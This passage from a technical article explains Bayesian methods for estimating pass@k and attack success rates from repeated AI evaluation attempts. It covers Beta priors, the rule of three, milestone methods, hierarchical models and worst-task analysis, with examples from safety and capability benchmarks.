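Two points from the comments on the post also apply to AI tests. The first is that the simple calculation works well when there are far more years of data than years to forecast. Similarly, the ten-point gap at k = 10 falls to under two points after a hundred attempts. The second is that the underlying risk changes over long periods, so a model with one unknown but constant rate no longer fits. A developer who updates a model or its safeguards partway through a series of attempts causes the same problem.

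### Calculating the result

With a Beta posterior, an evaluator can get every figure in the table from a formula:

1. Choose the prior's a and b, count the successes c among n attempts, and set α = a + c and β = b + n − c.
2. Calculate the mean and variance from the beta-function ratios. For large counts, subtract logarithms of the beta function before converting back, because the function's own values can be too small for a computer to store.
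3. Find the 2.5%, 50% and 97.5% points of Beta(α, β) with a statistics package, and put each one through 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Simulation gives the same results and needs no special functions beyond a random-number generator for the Beta distribution:

1. Draw 100,000 values of p from Beta(α, β).
2. Convert each one to 1 − (1 − p)^k.
3. Take the mean and standard deviation of the converted values, then sort them and cut off the lowest and highest 2.5% to get the interval.

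In the running example at k = 10, the random error in the simulated mean would typically be under 0.1 percentage points. The evaluator should convert each draw of p before averaging, because averaging first would bring back the 84% error.

Simulation also extends easily to other quantities. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) draws from Beta posteriors for 100 prompts in under a second on an ordinary processor, with no further calls to the model. On JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, the paper finds a 90% posterior probability that, for at least one request, the tested model responds safely less than 2% of the time. An attacker who repeated such a request would succeed on almost every attempt.

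### The Scorio library

Hariri and colleagues publish Scorio, a free software library for scoring repeated attempts that is available in Python, Julia and JavaScript. Version 0.2.4 of the Python package came out in November 2026. The user supplies a table of zeros and ones, with a row for each task and a column for each attempt. The function `pass_at_k` returns the unbiased estimate, and `pass_at_k_ci` returns a posterior mean, a standard deviation and a 95% credible interval.

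The Scorio source code gives each task its own Beta posterior, with a flat prior unless the user chooses another. It calculates the mean and variance of pass@k from the exact ratios above. For several tasks, it averages the means, adds up the variances, and divides the square root of that sum by the number of tasks.

The interval is less exact. Scorio's *Evaluation API* gives it as the mean plus or minus a multiple of the standard deviation (1.96 for a 95% interval), cut off at 0 and 1. This would be right if the posterior were normal (a symmetric bell curve), but for a single task the posterior can be far from normal, as the running example shows.

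| k | Interval by Scorio's method | Exact equal-tailed interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% to 36.9% | 2.3% to 41.3% |
| 5 | 9.5% to 98.8% | 10.9% to 93.0% |
| 10 | 30.1% to 100% | 20.6% to 99.5% |

At k = 1, the calculated lower endpoint is −3.6%, which Scorio raises to 0. But p cannot be 0, because the model has already succeeded once. At k = 10, the calculated upper endpoint is 117.5%, which Scorio lowers to 100%. The resulting interval contains 94.5% of the posterior probability, close to the intended 95%, but the remaining 5.5% all lies below the lower endpoint of 30%. The probability that the true value is below 30% is therefore more than twice the intended 2.5%.

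The example in Scorio's documentation uses the same cut-off. It has two tasks, one with three successes in five attempts and the other with four. For k = 2 the mean is 83.9% and the standard deviation is 9.7 points, so the upper endpoint would be 103% without the cut-off. Hariri and colleagues note that the posterior for a benchmark's average score becomes approximately normal as the number of questions grows, so the approximation improves with more tasks. For one task, or for a few tasks with scores near 0 or 1, converting the exact endpoints or simulating is safer and takes little extra work.

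Scorio also returns an error if k is larger than n. Only the unbiased estimator needs that limit, but `pass_at_k_ci` applies the same check to the Bayesian formula, so a user with ten attempts would have to calculate the posterior for pass@50 separately.

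## What can be concluded when every attempt failed, and how much does the prior matter?

Suppose the model in the running example had failed all ten attempts. The estimated standard error would be zero, which is misleading. Developers hope to see no successes when they test whether a model can do something dangerous, and anyone who relies on the test needs to know how much risk remains. The Bayesian calculation still works with no successes, but its answer depends heavily on the prior.

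### Formulas for a record with no successes

With a flat prior, n failures give the posterior Beta(1, n + 1), whose density at p is (n + 1)(1 − p)^n. Since B(1, β) equals 1/β, the general formula for the mean simplifies to

posterior mean of pass@k = k/(n + 1 + k).

For an upper bound, start with p. The posterior probability that p is above some value x is the area under the density to the right of x, which is (1 − x)^(n+1). This equals 0.05 when 1 − x is 0.05^(1/(n+1)). Raising 1 − x to the power k converts the bound on p into one on pass@k:

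95% upper bound on pass@k = 1 − 0.05^(k/(n+1)).

After ten failures, the mean of pass@10 is 10/21, or 48%, and the upper bound is 93%. At k = 11, the mean and the bound are exactly 50% and 95%, because the posterior for pass@11 is flat. In general, a flat prior on p followed by n failures gives a flat posterior for pass@(n + 1).

The bound is one-sided because an equal-tailed 95% interval for pass@100 would start at 21% after ten failures, even though there is no evidence that the model can succeed at all. That 21% comes entirely from the prior. By contrast, *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the lower end of the exact confidence interval is zero when no harmful output appears.

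To keep the upper bound under 10%, 0.05^(k/(n+1)) must be above 0.9. Taking logarithms gives n + 1 > k × ln 0.05/ln 0.9, or about 28.4k. So the evaluator needs about 28 attempts, all of them failures, for every attempt in k.

| Upper bound on pass@k | Failures needed, k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| under 50% | 4 | 43 | 432 |
| under 10% | 28 | 284 | 2,843 |
| under 1% | 298 | 2,980 | 29,807 |

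At 12 hours each, 284 attempts would take 142 days of running time. A model that meets the standard could also fail the test. If a model's p is 0.1%, its pass@10 is only 1%, but it would succeed at least once in 284 attempts about a quarter of the time. Keeping the posterior mean under 10% takes far fewer attempts, requiring nine failures for every attempt in k.

### The rule of three

Doctors have long used a shortcut for the same problem. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons that if a complication has not happened in n patients, and n is above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its risk is about 3/n. The exact limit is the risk p at which there would be a 5% probability of seeing no complications in n patients, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For small p, this gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n = 2.996/n, which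 rounds to 3/n.

The flat prior gives almost the same answer, 3/(n + 1), as if the evaluator had seen one more failure. The shortcut is rough at n = 10, where it gives 30%, while the exact confidence limit is 25.9% and the flat-prior bound is 23.8%. For k attempts, the shortcut puts pass@k at no more than about 3k/n when that number is small. A 10% limit then requires 30 failures for each of the k attempts, close to the 28 above.

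Kaur (2026) applies the rule to safety tests in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. If a model gives no harmful response to the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, the upper limit on its chance of giving one per prompt is 0.57%, or one in 174. At that limit, a hundred further prompts of the same kind would have a 44% chance of producing at least one harmful response.

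The rule of three gives an upper limit on the rate of an event, but people sometimes misread it as a limit on the number of future events. *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2009) points out that after n trials with no events, the probability of at most three events in the next n must be calculated from the predictive distribution. With a flat prior and a large n, that probability is 93.75%, slightly below 95%. The paper suggests a "Rule of Four" for counts.

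### Four priors, one record

Ten failures in a row have a 90% probability if p is 1% and a 99% probability if p is 0.1%, so they do little to distinguish these values from each other, or from zero. But pass@100 is 63% if p is 1% and 9.5% if p is 0.1%. A forecast for a hundred attempts therefore depends on how the prior spreads its probability over small values of p, and four reasonable-looking priors give very different forecasts.

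With the flat prior, the formula above gives a mean pass@100 of 100/111, or 0.90.

The Jeffreys prior is Beta(½, ½), whose density is highest near 0 and 1. After ten failures, the posterior is Beta(½, 10½). The chance that the next hundred attempts all fail is then 10.5/11 × 11.5/12 × … × 109.5/110, or 0.30, so the mean pass@100 is 0.70.

An evaluator could instead make the prior flat for pass@100 itself. Then (1 − p)^100 is also uniform between 0 and 1, so p has a Beta(1, 100) prior. A flat prior on p would become the same distribution after 99 failures. After ten actual failures, the Beta(1, 100) prior becomes Beta(1, 110), and the mean pass@100 is 100/210, or about 0.48.

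The last prior puts probability 1/2 on p being exactly zero and spreads the other half evenly from 0 to 1. If p is zero, ten failures are certain. If p comes from the flat half, their probability is the integral of (1 − p)^10 from 0 to 1, which is 1/11. After ten failures, the odds that the model can succeed at all are therefore 1 to 11, so the probability falls from 1/2 to 1/12. If it can succeed, the mean pass@100 is 0.90 as before, so the overall mean is 0.90/12, or 0.075.

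| Prior | Mean pass@100 before any attempts | Mean after 10 failures | 95% upper bound after 10 failures | Mean after 1,000 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat for p | 99% | 90% | nearly 100% | 9.1% |
| Jeffreys | 94% | 70% | nearly 100% | 4.7% |
| Flat for pass@100 | 50% | 48% | 93% | 8.3% |
| Even odds that p is zero | 49.5% | 7.5% | 99% | 0.009% |

The upper bounds differ much less than the means do. Even the evaluator with a mean of 7.5% has an upper bound of 99%, because this evaluator still assigns a 1/12 probability, which is more than 5%, to the model being able to succeed, and most values of p above zero make at least one success in a hundred attempts almost certain. Ten failures cannot rule out a very high pass@100 under any of the four priors.

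After a thousand failures, the first three means are within a factor of two of each other, while the fourth is hundreds of times lower. One success in ten attempts would also have brought the four forecasts closer together, with means of pass@100 between 73% and 99%.

### Why a flat prior on p is not neutral about pass@k

A flat prior on p is more optimistic than most people are about a hard task that no model has solved. Setting n to 0 in the formula for the mean gives k/(k + 1), so before the model has made any attempt, an evaluator with this prior expects a pass@100 of 99%. Pass@100 is above 50% whenever p is above 0.7%, so the evaluator is also 99.3% sure that the model would more likely than not succeed within a hundred attempts.

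In his lecture slides, Agresti traces the general objection to the statistician R. A. Fisher, who pointed out in 1956 that uniform priors on other scales lead to different results. Choosing another scale doesn't solve the problem, because the prior will be neutral for only one value of k. For example, a prior that is flat for pass@100 has a mean of 9% for pass@10 and 91% for pass@1,000.

Jeffreys's rule partly solves this problem by producing equivalent priors whichever scale the evaluator starts from. Applied to pass@100 or to p, it gives the same Beta(½, ½) distribution for p. However, the mean pass@100 under this prior is still 94% before any data.

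### Choosing a prior

The case for a default prior is that nobody can adjust it to suit a particular result. Tuyl and colleagues favour the flat prior because it is one of only two common defaults that agree with the rule of three, which uses no prior.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue against using default priors when every attempt has failed. They compared Beta(a, a) priors with a between 0 and 1, a range that includes the usual defaults. After ten trials without an event, the 95% upper bound on p ranged from almost zero to 23.8%, depending on a. All these priors also put half their probability on values of p above 50%, which makes little sense for an event expected to be rare.

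They instead use what people already know. In one of their examples, an older X-ray contrast agent causes a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients, and none of the first 167 patients given a new agent has reacted. They chose a prior with a mean of 0.15% and a 95% probability that the new agent's risk is below 0.75%. After the 167 patients, the upper bound on that risk was 0.11%, compared with 1.8% from the rule of three.

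For AI models, an earlier model takes the place of the old agent. Suppose an earlier model failed 200 attempts at the same task, and the new one has failed ten. Counting the old failures in full gives the new model a mean pass@100 of 32%, while counting each as a tenth of a failure gives 76%. The right weight depends on how similar the models are. Dangerous-capability tests are needed because the new model may be much more capable than the old one, and giving the old failures full weight would assume that the two are equally capable.

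Hariri and colleagues tested priors of this kind in a simulation of eight models and their updated versions. Using the original models' results as a prior made rankings of the updated models more accurate when those models had few trials of their own. However, a prior based on 16 old trials per question made the rankings less accurate once there were many new trials. Evaluators can also estimate a prior from the model's results on other tasks.

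Etz and Wagenmakers (2015), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test*, trace the idea of putting a lump of probability at an exact value to papers by Dorothy Wrinch and Jeffreys from 1919 to 1923. They credit the first explicit mixture of a lump and a smooth curve to the biologist J. B. S. Haldane in 1932. Haldane wanted to know how often two genes in a plant separate in inheritance. The plant has twelve pairs of chromosomes, so two random genes have an 11/12 chance of being on different pairs, in which case they separate exactly half the time.

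Haldane knew the mechanism behind his lump and its size, but an evaluator of AI models rarely knows either. A language model usually gives at least a tiny probability to every token, so "p is zero" is best read as "p is too small to matter". The evaluator has to judge how large the lump should be, and that judgement strongly affects the estimate. After ten failures, a 10% prior chance that p is zero gives a mean pass@100 of 41%, while a 90% chance gives 0.9%.

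The half of the prior that is not at zero matters too. The 7.5% figure is low partly because "flat otherwise" implies that a model with the ability would probably succeed often, so ten failures count strongly against the ability. If the evaluator keeps the even odds but makes the other half flat for pass@100, the mean rises to 23%, because that prior gives more weight to weak or unreliable abilities, and a model with one of those would often fail ten times in a row. In *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors*, Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues found that an explicit lump at zero was particularly informative on a benchmark where many tasks had a p close to zero.

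### Do priors invite convenient answers?

A developer who wants to release a model could report the 7.5%, and a critic could report the 90%, from the same ten failures. Choosing the prior before the test removes some of this freedom, but a developer can still choose one that favours release.

Reporting estimates under several priors, along with n and c, addresses the problem more directly. Readers can see how much the estimate depends on the prior and can substitute their own. The choice of prior hardly matters if the estimates agree, but if they range from 7.5% to 90%, ten attempts are too few to forecast the outcome of a hundred.

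Salako and Muhammad (2025) take a stricter approach in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. They ask assessors to state only the beliefs they can support with evidence, such as the probability that a failure rate lies in a certain range. Their method then finds the prior that gives the worst forecast among all those that fit these beliefs.

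In the running example, their formula shows that even odds on zero support little by themselves. The worst prior puts the other half of the probability at a p of about 2.9%, which is low enough for ten failures in a row to be plausible and high enough to make a success in a hundred attempts likely. The predictive probability of a success in the next hundred attempts is then 40%. That figure falls by more than four fifths if the evaluator also assumes a flat curve for the other half, which they may have no evidence for. Salako and Muhammad stress that whether a prior is cautious depends on the claim, since the worst prior for one forecast may not be the worst for another.

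Avoiding a prior by using an upper bound such as 3/n is cautious about p, but it can make a later calculation understate a risk. Winkler and colleagues took up the subject after Smith's newborn daughter tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder, the first positive after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule-of-three bound as the false-positive rate put her chance of having the disorder at 1.8%. Using the posterior mean instead, with a prior based on expert advice, put it at 5.3%. They conclude that analysts should be candid about the whole distribution and not build caution into the inputs.

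Decisions also involve prior beliefs, whether or not anyone writes them down, and writing them down lets others dispute them. Kaur works out how many clean results a regulator needs from the prior odds that a model is unsafe and how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be relative to the other. If the odds are even and missing a danger is a hundred times as bad as a needless delay, the regulator needs 915 clean prompts before treating the harm rate as 0.5% rather than 1%. For rates of 0.005% and 0.01%, the regulator needs 92,097.

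### Getting more information from failures

Two agents can each fail all ten attempts at a task even though one gets stuck at the first step and the other just before the end. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to use this partial progress. Their milestone method divides a task into ordered steps. Evaluators start the agent several times at each step, as if it had already finished the earlier ones, and multiply the estimated success rates to estimate the chance of completing the whole task.

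One task, "Implement paper", had four milestones. Two early Gemini models each failed all ten runs at every milestone. With a flat prior for each milestone, the 97.5% upper bound on the chance of completing the whole task was below 1 in 2,700. Getting the same bound from complete attempts would take almost 10,000 failures. The milestone method needs only 40 short runs because it assumes that the agent has to pass through all four milestones.

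When an agent could not pass a milestone, the researchers used a second method, expert best-of-N. At each step the model writes N possible continuations, and software ranks them by the probability the model gives them. A human expert then picks the first one that would make progress. If that continuation is number i on the list, the method multiplies the estimated chance of success by 1/(i(i + 1)).

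Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, tested both methods on ten tasks that models could sometimes complete, to compare the estimates with real success rates. They ran each full task 100 times and each milestone 100 times. When a success had to include every milestone in order, the real rate fell outside the milestone method's 97.5% interval for only one task. When only the final answer counted, it fell outside for seven of the ten, and the milestone estimates were consistently too low because agents had found routes that skipped or reordered the milestones.

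Expert best-of-N did worse, with estimates that had little relation to the real rates and were always too low. The factor 1/(i(i + 1)) is at most one half, even when the model's first choice is right, so a task with 20 trivial steps would get an estimate below one in a million even if the agent completed it every time. In a safety test, both errors make a model look less dangerous than it is. Højmark and colleagues proposed borrowing better methods from the study of rare events, such as those physicists use in simulations.

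Later work has mostly tried to state more precisely what can be concluded from a record of failures. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the "Implement paper" record for an agent that keeps trying. They calculated how many tries at individual milestones the agent could make with its chance of finishing the task still at most 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The limit is 185 tries if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but only 10 if the agent keeps its progress.

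The difference arises because the risk grows faster with the number of tries, B, when an agent keeps its progress. Suppose each try succeeds with a small probability q. An agent that loses its progress after a failure needs four successes in a row, so its chance of finishing within B tries is roughly B × q^4. An agent that keeps its progress needs four successes anywhere in the B tries, so its chance is roughly (B × q)^4/24. Doubling B doubles the first figure and multiplies the second by 16. Both limits assume that an agent does no better in states it reaches itself than in those the evaluators prepared, which the test does not check.

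Another approach is to learn from many prompts at once. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) addresses unsafe outputs so rare, perhaps one in a million, that ten samples per prompt will almost never include one. It describes training a model to predict, from the prompt, a lower bound on the number of samples needed to get the first unsafe output. If every sample for a prompt is safe, the training data records only that the first unsafe output would take more samples than were drawn.

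Evaluators can also make each failure more informative. Kaur recommends running the same test on a reference model known to have the ability. If a testing campaign would give a positive result for 90% of capable models and 10% of safe ones, a single failed campaign cuts the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of nine. If fixed prompts had a harm rate of 0.1% for dangerous models and 0.05% for safe ones, the same reduction would take about 4,400 clean results. If the campaign would succeed equally often against both kinds of model, its failure gives no information about which kind is being tested.

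## How do results on other tasks change the estimate?

After ten failures, the forecast for a hundred attempts depended mostly on the prior, and an evaluator with only one task has little to base a prior on. On a benchmark, the model has also attempted dozens or hundreds of other tasks. The evaluator can base the prior on those results, because they show how often the model solves tasks of this kind.

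### Why adding up the successes first goes wrong

Putting a benchmark's average p into the pass@k formula usually gives too high a figure, as the Codex results showed. So does using total successes divided by total attempts as p. In an example from Milletarì and Kundu, p is 0.2 on three quarters of the tasks and 0.8 on the rest, so the average p is 0.35. Using that average gives a pass@5 of 1 − 0.65^5, or 0.88.

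The benchmark's true pass@5, averaged over all its tasks, is lower, at 0.75. It is 0.67 on the hard tasks and almost 1 on the easy ones.

### Two meanings of a Beta distribution

In the running example, Beta(2, 10) describes an evaluator's belief about one task after one success in ten attempts. A Beta distribution can also describe how the true p varies from task to task. If a benchmark's tasks follow Beta(4, 6), their average p is 40%, and 19 out of 20 tasks have a p between 14% and 70%.

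More attempts at one task narrow the curve for that task, eventually to a single point. More attempts at every task would show the shape of Beta(4, 6) more exactly but wouldn't narrow it, because its width reflects real differences between the tasks.

The observed success rates vary more than the true ones. Even if every task had a p of 40%, the rates from ten attempts each would have a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. A hierarchical model separates this random variation from the real differences between tasks, and uses the distribution of p across the whole group as the prior for each task.

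### Fitting the group and updating each task

The model assumes that each task's p comes from a shared Beta(a, b), and that the number of successes given p is binomial. Averaging the binomial probability over the Beta curve gives the beta-binomial likelihood:

probability of c successes in n attempts = C(n, c) × B(a + c, b + n − c) / B(a, b).

With Beta(4, 6), the probability of exactly one success in ten attempts is 8.7%, compared with 4.0% if every task had a p of 40%. The probability is higher with Beta(4, 6) because the distribution allows for some harder tasks.

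An evaluator can then estimate pass@k in four steps:

1. Count the successes and attempts for each task.
2. Calculate the beta-binomial likelihood of each count for a trial pair of values a and b, and add up the logarithms.
3. Search by computer for the a and b that make this sum largest. This is the maximum-likelihood fit.
4. Update each task to Beta(a + c, b + n − c), calculate its posterior mean for pass@k, and average over the tasks.

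*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) fits the curve this way to counts from a pilot run. It also uses a more flexible method that doesn't assume a Beta shape. This method fixes 200 possible values of p, packed closely near 0 and 1, and estimates the share of tasks with each value.

The average success rate mainly determines a/(a + b), and the spread of the rates determines a + b. If the tasks follow Beta(4, 6) and each gets ten attempts, the observed rates have a variance of 0.044. Half of this comes from luck and half from real differences between tasks. With only one attempt per task, all values of a and b with the same a/(a + b) fit equally well, so the evaluator needs repeated attempts on at least some tasks to estimate a + b.

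A simpler method fits the Beta curve directly to the observed rates. Feng and colleagues point out that this ignores the noise in those rates. In the example, matching the curve to the mean and variance of the observed rates would give an a + b of about 4.5 instead of 10, which exaggerates the differences between tasks. A direct maximum-likelihood fit also needs the logarithm of each rate, so it fails when a task has no successes. The beta-binomial likelihood avoids both problems.

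Estimating the prior from the data and then treating it as known is called empirical Bayes. It works well when there are many tasks. When there are few, the estimates of a and b are uncertain, and ignoring this makes the posteriors too narrow. A fully Bayesian analysis also puts a prior on a and b and averages over their plausible values. This usually requires Markov chain Monte Carlo, a way of drawing random samples from a distribution that has no simple formula.

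### One success in ten, on two benchmarks

The task in the running example could belong to a benchmark whose fitted curve is Beta(4, 6), with an average p of 40%, or to a much harder one whose fitted curve is Beta(0.5, 9.5), with an average p of 5%. The table compares the results for both cases with those from the flat prior.

| Prior for the task | Posterior after 1 success in 10 | Mean of p | Mean of pass@10 |
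|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | Beta(2, 10) | 16.7% | 74% |
| Easier benchmark, Beta(4, 6) | Beta(5, 15) | 25% | 90% |
| Harder benchmark, Beta(0.5, 9.5) | Beta(1.5, 18.5) | 7.5% | 47% |

The same result, one success in ten attempts, gives an estimated pass@10 of 90% on the easier benchmark, where it was probably bad luck, and 47% on the harder one, where it was probably good luck.

This movement towards the group is called shrinkage. If m is the group's mean and s = a + b, then

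posterior mean of p = (c + s × m) / (n + s).

The group therefore counts as s extra attempts with a success rate of m. Both benchmarks in the table have an s of 10, equal to the number of real attempts, so each estimate is halfway between the observed 10% and the group's mean. With ten successes in a hundred attempts, the estimates would be 12.7% and 9.5%, because the task's own results would count ten times as much as the group's.

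*DIAG* (2026), a method for choosing mathematics questions to train models on, uses the same formula to score topics. It sets m to the overall rate across topics and treats s as an adjustable smoothing strength, so that a few results don't move a topic's score too much.

Shrinkage improves the estimates on average. If p follows a Beta(4, 6) distribution across tasks, the typical error after ten attempts is 15 percentage points for the observed rate and 10 for the shrunken estimate. But shrinkage can make the estimate for an individual task worse. On the easier benchmark, a task with a true p of 10% would get an average estimate of 25%.

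The method also assumes that the evaluator knew nothing beforehand that set one task apart from the rest. If the benchmark's designers have labelled some tasks as hard, the statistical model should have a separate mean for those tasks.

### When many tasks are never solved

A benchmark may contain tasks that the AI model cannot solve at all. A zero-inflated model allows for this by adding a third quantity, the share of tasks with a p of zero, and using a Beta curve for the rest. An evaluator can estimate this share from the results on a benchmark, but has to guess it when there is only one task.

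Suppose the model's success rates on solvable tasks follow Beta(4, 6). It would fail ten times in a row on about 3% of those tasks. If 30 out of 100 tasks have no successes in ten attempts, the lump of unsolvable tasks must make up about 28% of all tasks. A task with ten failures therefore has a 92% chance of being in the lump, and its mean pass@100 is about 8%. Under Beta(4, 6) alone, its mean pass@100 would be above 99.9%.

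The lump of impossible tasks is harder to detect if many of the solvable tasks are very difficult. Under Beta(0.5, 9.5), the model would fail all ten attempts on 69% of tasks even if none were impossible. Impossible and very difficult tasks then produce almost the same success counts, and the evaluator would need many more attempts to tell them apart. The difference matters most in forecasts for large k.

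Verine and colleagues found that an explicit lump helped when each task had few attempts. They studied empirical-Bayes models on three programming benchmarks, CodeContests, MBPP and HumanEval. Their estimators combine information across tasks to estimate a benchmark's pass@k and to judge when further sampling is likely to help. They also studied a measure of how much a model could improve, but its meaning depends on how well the fitted prior approximates the real spread of p.

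### HiBayES

AISI has released a software package for hierarchical models. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) demonstrate it on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that an AI agent answers using tools such as web search. They tested four models on 165 tasks, with ten repeats per task and model. They ran two of the models, OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, at several levels of reasoning effort, and collected 11,650 observations in total.

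On most tasks, the AI models either succeeded every time or failed every time. A Beta distribution with a and b both below 1 can describe this pattern, because its curve rises towards both 0 and 1. The researchers compared a beta-binomial model, which gives each task its own success probability, with an otherwise identical binomial model. The beta-binomial model did better on WAIC, which estimates how well a statistical model would predict new data, and the researchers recommend it for tests of agents.

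With a curve of this shape, the group has little effect on the estimate for a task with mixed results. Under Beta(0.2, 0.3), one success in ten attempts gives a mean p of 11.4%, close to the observed 10%. The effect is much larger when all ten attempts fail: the mean p is 1.9%, compared with 8.3% under the flat prior, and the mean pass@100 is 38% instead of 90%.

HiBayES can also include known features of the tasks and the models. In the GAIA analysis, the expected success rate depended on the model, the task, its difficulty and the reasoning effort. More reasoning effort helped o3-mini at all three difficulty levels but helped o1 only on the easy and medium tasks.

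In another example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. Its estimated success rates were 47% for coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (83% to 85%). Averaging all the answers gives about 78%, because most of the questions were about reasoning. The hierarchical estimate of overall performance was about midway between the two rates. Averaging the two subject scores would also give a midpoint, but Luettgau and colleagues argue that it would not give a reliable standard error.

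*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares hierarchical models with three simpler methods. Methods that ignored the grouping of the data gave biased estimates, which could make models appear to differ when they didn't. The cluster bootstrap, one of the simpler methods, accounts for the grouping by resampling whole groups of results, but its estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times as sensitive to the amount of data as those from the hierarchical models.

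### Why more attempts cannot replace more tasks

Suppose an evaluator chooses M tasks at random from a large population of similar tasks and runs n attempts at each. The average score can be too high or too low because the sample contains unusually easy or hard tasks, or because the model was lucky or unlucky in its attempts.

Let T be the variance of the true p across the population, and let L be the average of p(1 − p), the variance of a single attempt at a task with known p. One task's observed rate then has a variance of T + L/n. The tasks are independent, so averaging over M of them divides this by M:

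variance of the average score = (T + L/n) / M.

More tasks reduce both terms, while more attempts per task reduce only L/n, so the variance levels off at T/M.

The simulation by Milletarì and Kundu drew each of its 20 values of p uniformly from 0 to 1. Luck on individual attempts would by itself have produced a standard error of 2.0 points, compared with 7.3 in total.

The standard error of 2.5 points that Milletarì and Kundu got by treating all 400 attempts as independent would have been about right if each attempt had been at a different task. The table uses the formula to show how the expected standard error depends on how the evaluator divides the 400 attempts. For the simulated design, the formula gives 6.8 points, close to the 7.3 they estimated from their one random sample.

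| Tasks | Attempts per task | Standard error of the average p |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 2.5 points |
| 100 | 4 | 3.5 points |
| 20 | 20 | 6.8 points |
| 5 | 80 | 13.1 points |

The best way to estimate pass@1 is to spread the attempts over as many tasks as possible. Estimating pass@k for larger k also requires repeated attempts at the same task, because one attempt per task cannot distinguish a benchmark where the model has a 50% chance on every task from one where it always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest. Both benchmarks would have a pass@1 of 50%, but pass@10 would be 99.9% on the first and 50% on the second.

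The variance formula also works for pass@k if T is the variance of pass@k across tasks and L/n is replaced by the average variance of each task's estimate. When p is spread evenly from 0 to 1, as in the simulation, the standard deviation of pass@5 across tasks is 25 points. With a sample of 20 tasks, the standard error would therefore be at least 5.6 points, however many attempts the evaluator ran.

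These calculations assume that the results vary only as much as a binomial distribution predicts, but Buran and Čadek report in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* that repeated evaluations often vary more.

### This benchmark, or tasks like these?

The standard error is 2.0 points for a claim about the 20 simulated tasks themselves, where T doesn't matter, and 7.3 points for a claim about the wider population. A developer comparing two versions of a model on the same test may need only the smaller figure, but a customer who wants to know how the model will do on new work needs the larger one.

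GPT-6 Astra solved nine of the ten long hacking tasks in CyScenarioBench at least once. This result fully describes those ten tasks under the test's conditions. If they were a random sample of similar tasks, a flat prior would give a 95% credible interval from 59% to 98% for the share of all such tasks that Astra would solve under the same conditions. Running more attempts at the same ten tasks would barely narrow this interval.

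However, benchmark designers rarely choose tasks at random. They may look for tasks that are difficult, easy to grade or already public. Milletarì and Kundu warn that more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks. Fitting a hierarchical model to that mix would not correct it either.

Ten versions of one question provide less information than ten unrelated questions. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) groups prompts by meaning and assumes the prompts in each group share the same p. It gives each group a flat prior and weights the groups equally, so a large set of near-copies counts no more than a single unusual prompt.

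### The worst task

An average can hide a task with a very different p. A safety team may care most about the harmful request the model is least likely to refuse, and a company may care about the job its agent is least likely to finish. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* calculates a posterior for the lowest p on a benchmark.

The method gives each task its own Beta posterior. A computer draws one value of p from each posterior, records the lowest, and repeats this 10,000 times. The recorded values are samples from the posterior for the worst task's p. Since pass@k rises with p, the task with the lowest p also has the lowest pass@k, so putting each recorded value into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives a sample of the lowest pass@k.

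In a single run, the agent failed four of 15 household tasks from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. On repeated attempts, it solved two of those four at least 10 times out of 15. The posterior gave a 90% probability that even the hardest task had a success rate p of at least 3%. At that rate, the agent would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

The same draws can also give an estimate of how many tasks have a p above a chosen level. On 27 GAIA questions, the model answered 17 correctly in a single run, but the most probable number of questions with a p above 90% was 6.

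Evaluators can also use the posteriors to decide which task to try next. The paper tests a rule that picks the task whose next result should most reduce the uncertainty about how many tasks are above the threshold. On the two agent benchmarks, this rule needed 43–44% fewer attempts than trying every task equally often. It offered little advantage on JailbreakBench with a threshold of 95%, because the model refused nearly all the harmful requests almost every time.

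Treating the tasks as unrelated can make the worst one look worse than it is. Suppose a model succeeds in nine of ten attempts at each of 100 tasks. With separate flat priors, the posterior median for the lowest p is about 51%, because at least one of 100 uncertain values is likely to be very low. A hierarchical model would estimate p at close to 90% for every task, since identical records are no evidence that the tasks differ. The paper suggests hierarchical modelling as future work.

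Shrinkage can also make a safety test underestimate the risk from an unusual request. Suppose the success rates of a set of harmful requests follow Beta(0.2, 19.8), which has a mean of 1%, but one request works in three of ten attempts. Using this distribution as the prior lowers the estimate of that request's p from the observed 30% to 11%. Its mean ASR@10 is then 63%, compared with 94% under a flat prior. If the request uses a technique that the others don't, their results are weak evidence about it, and the evaluator should model it separately.

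## Can pass@k be forecast for more attempts than were run?

A safety team might run 20 attempts at each request in a test set and need to know what an attacker could do with 1,000. Running all 1,000 would cost fifty times as much. Kazdan and colleagues note that such forecasts would also be useful in training. Reinforcement learning on a hard problem needs some successes to learn from, so developers have to judge how many attempts to include.

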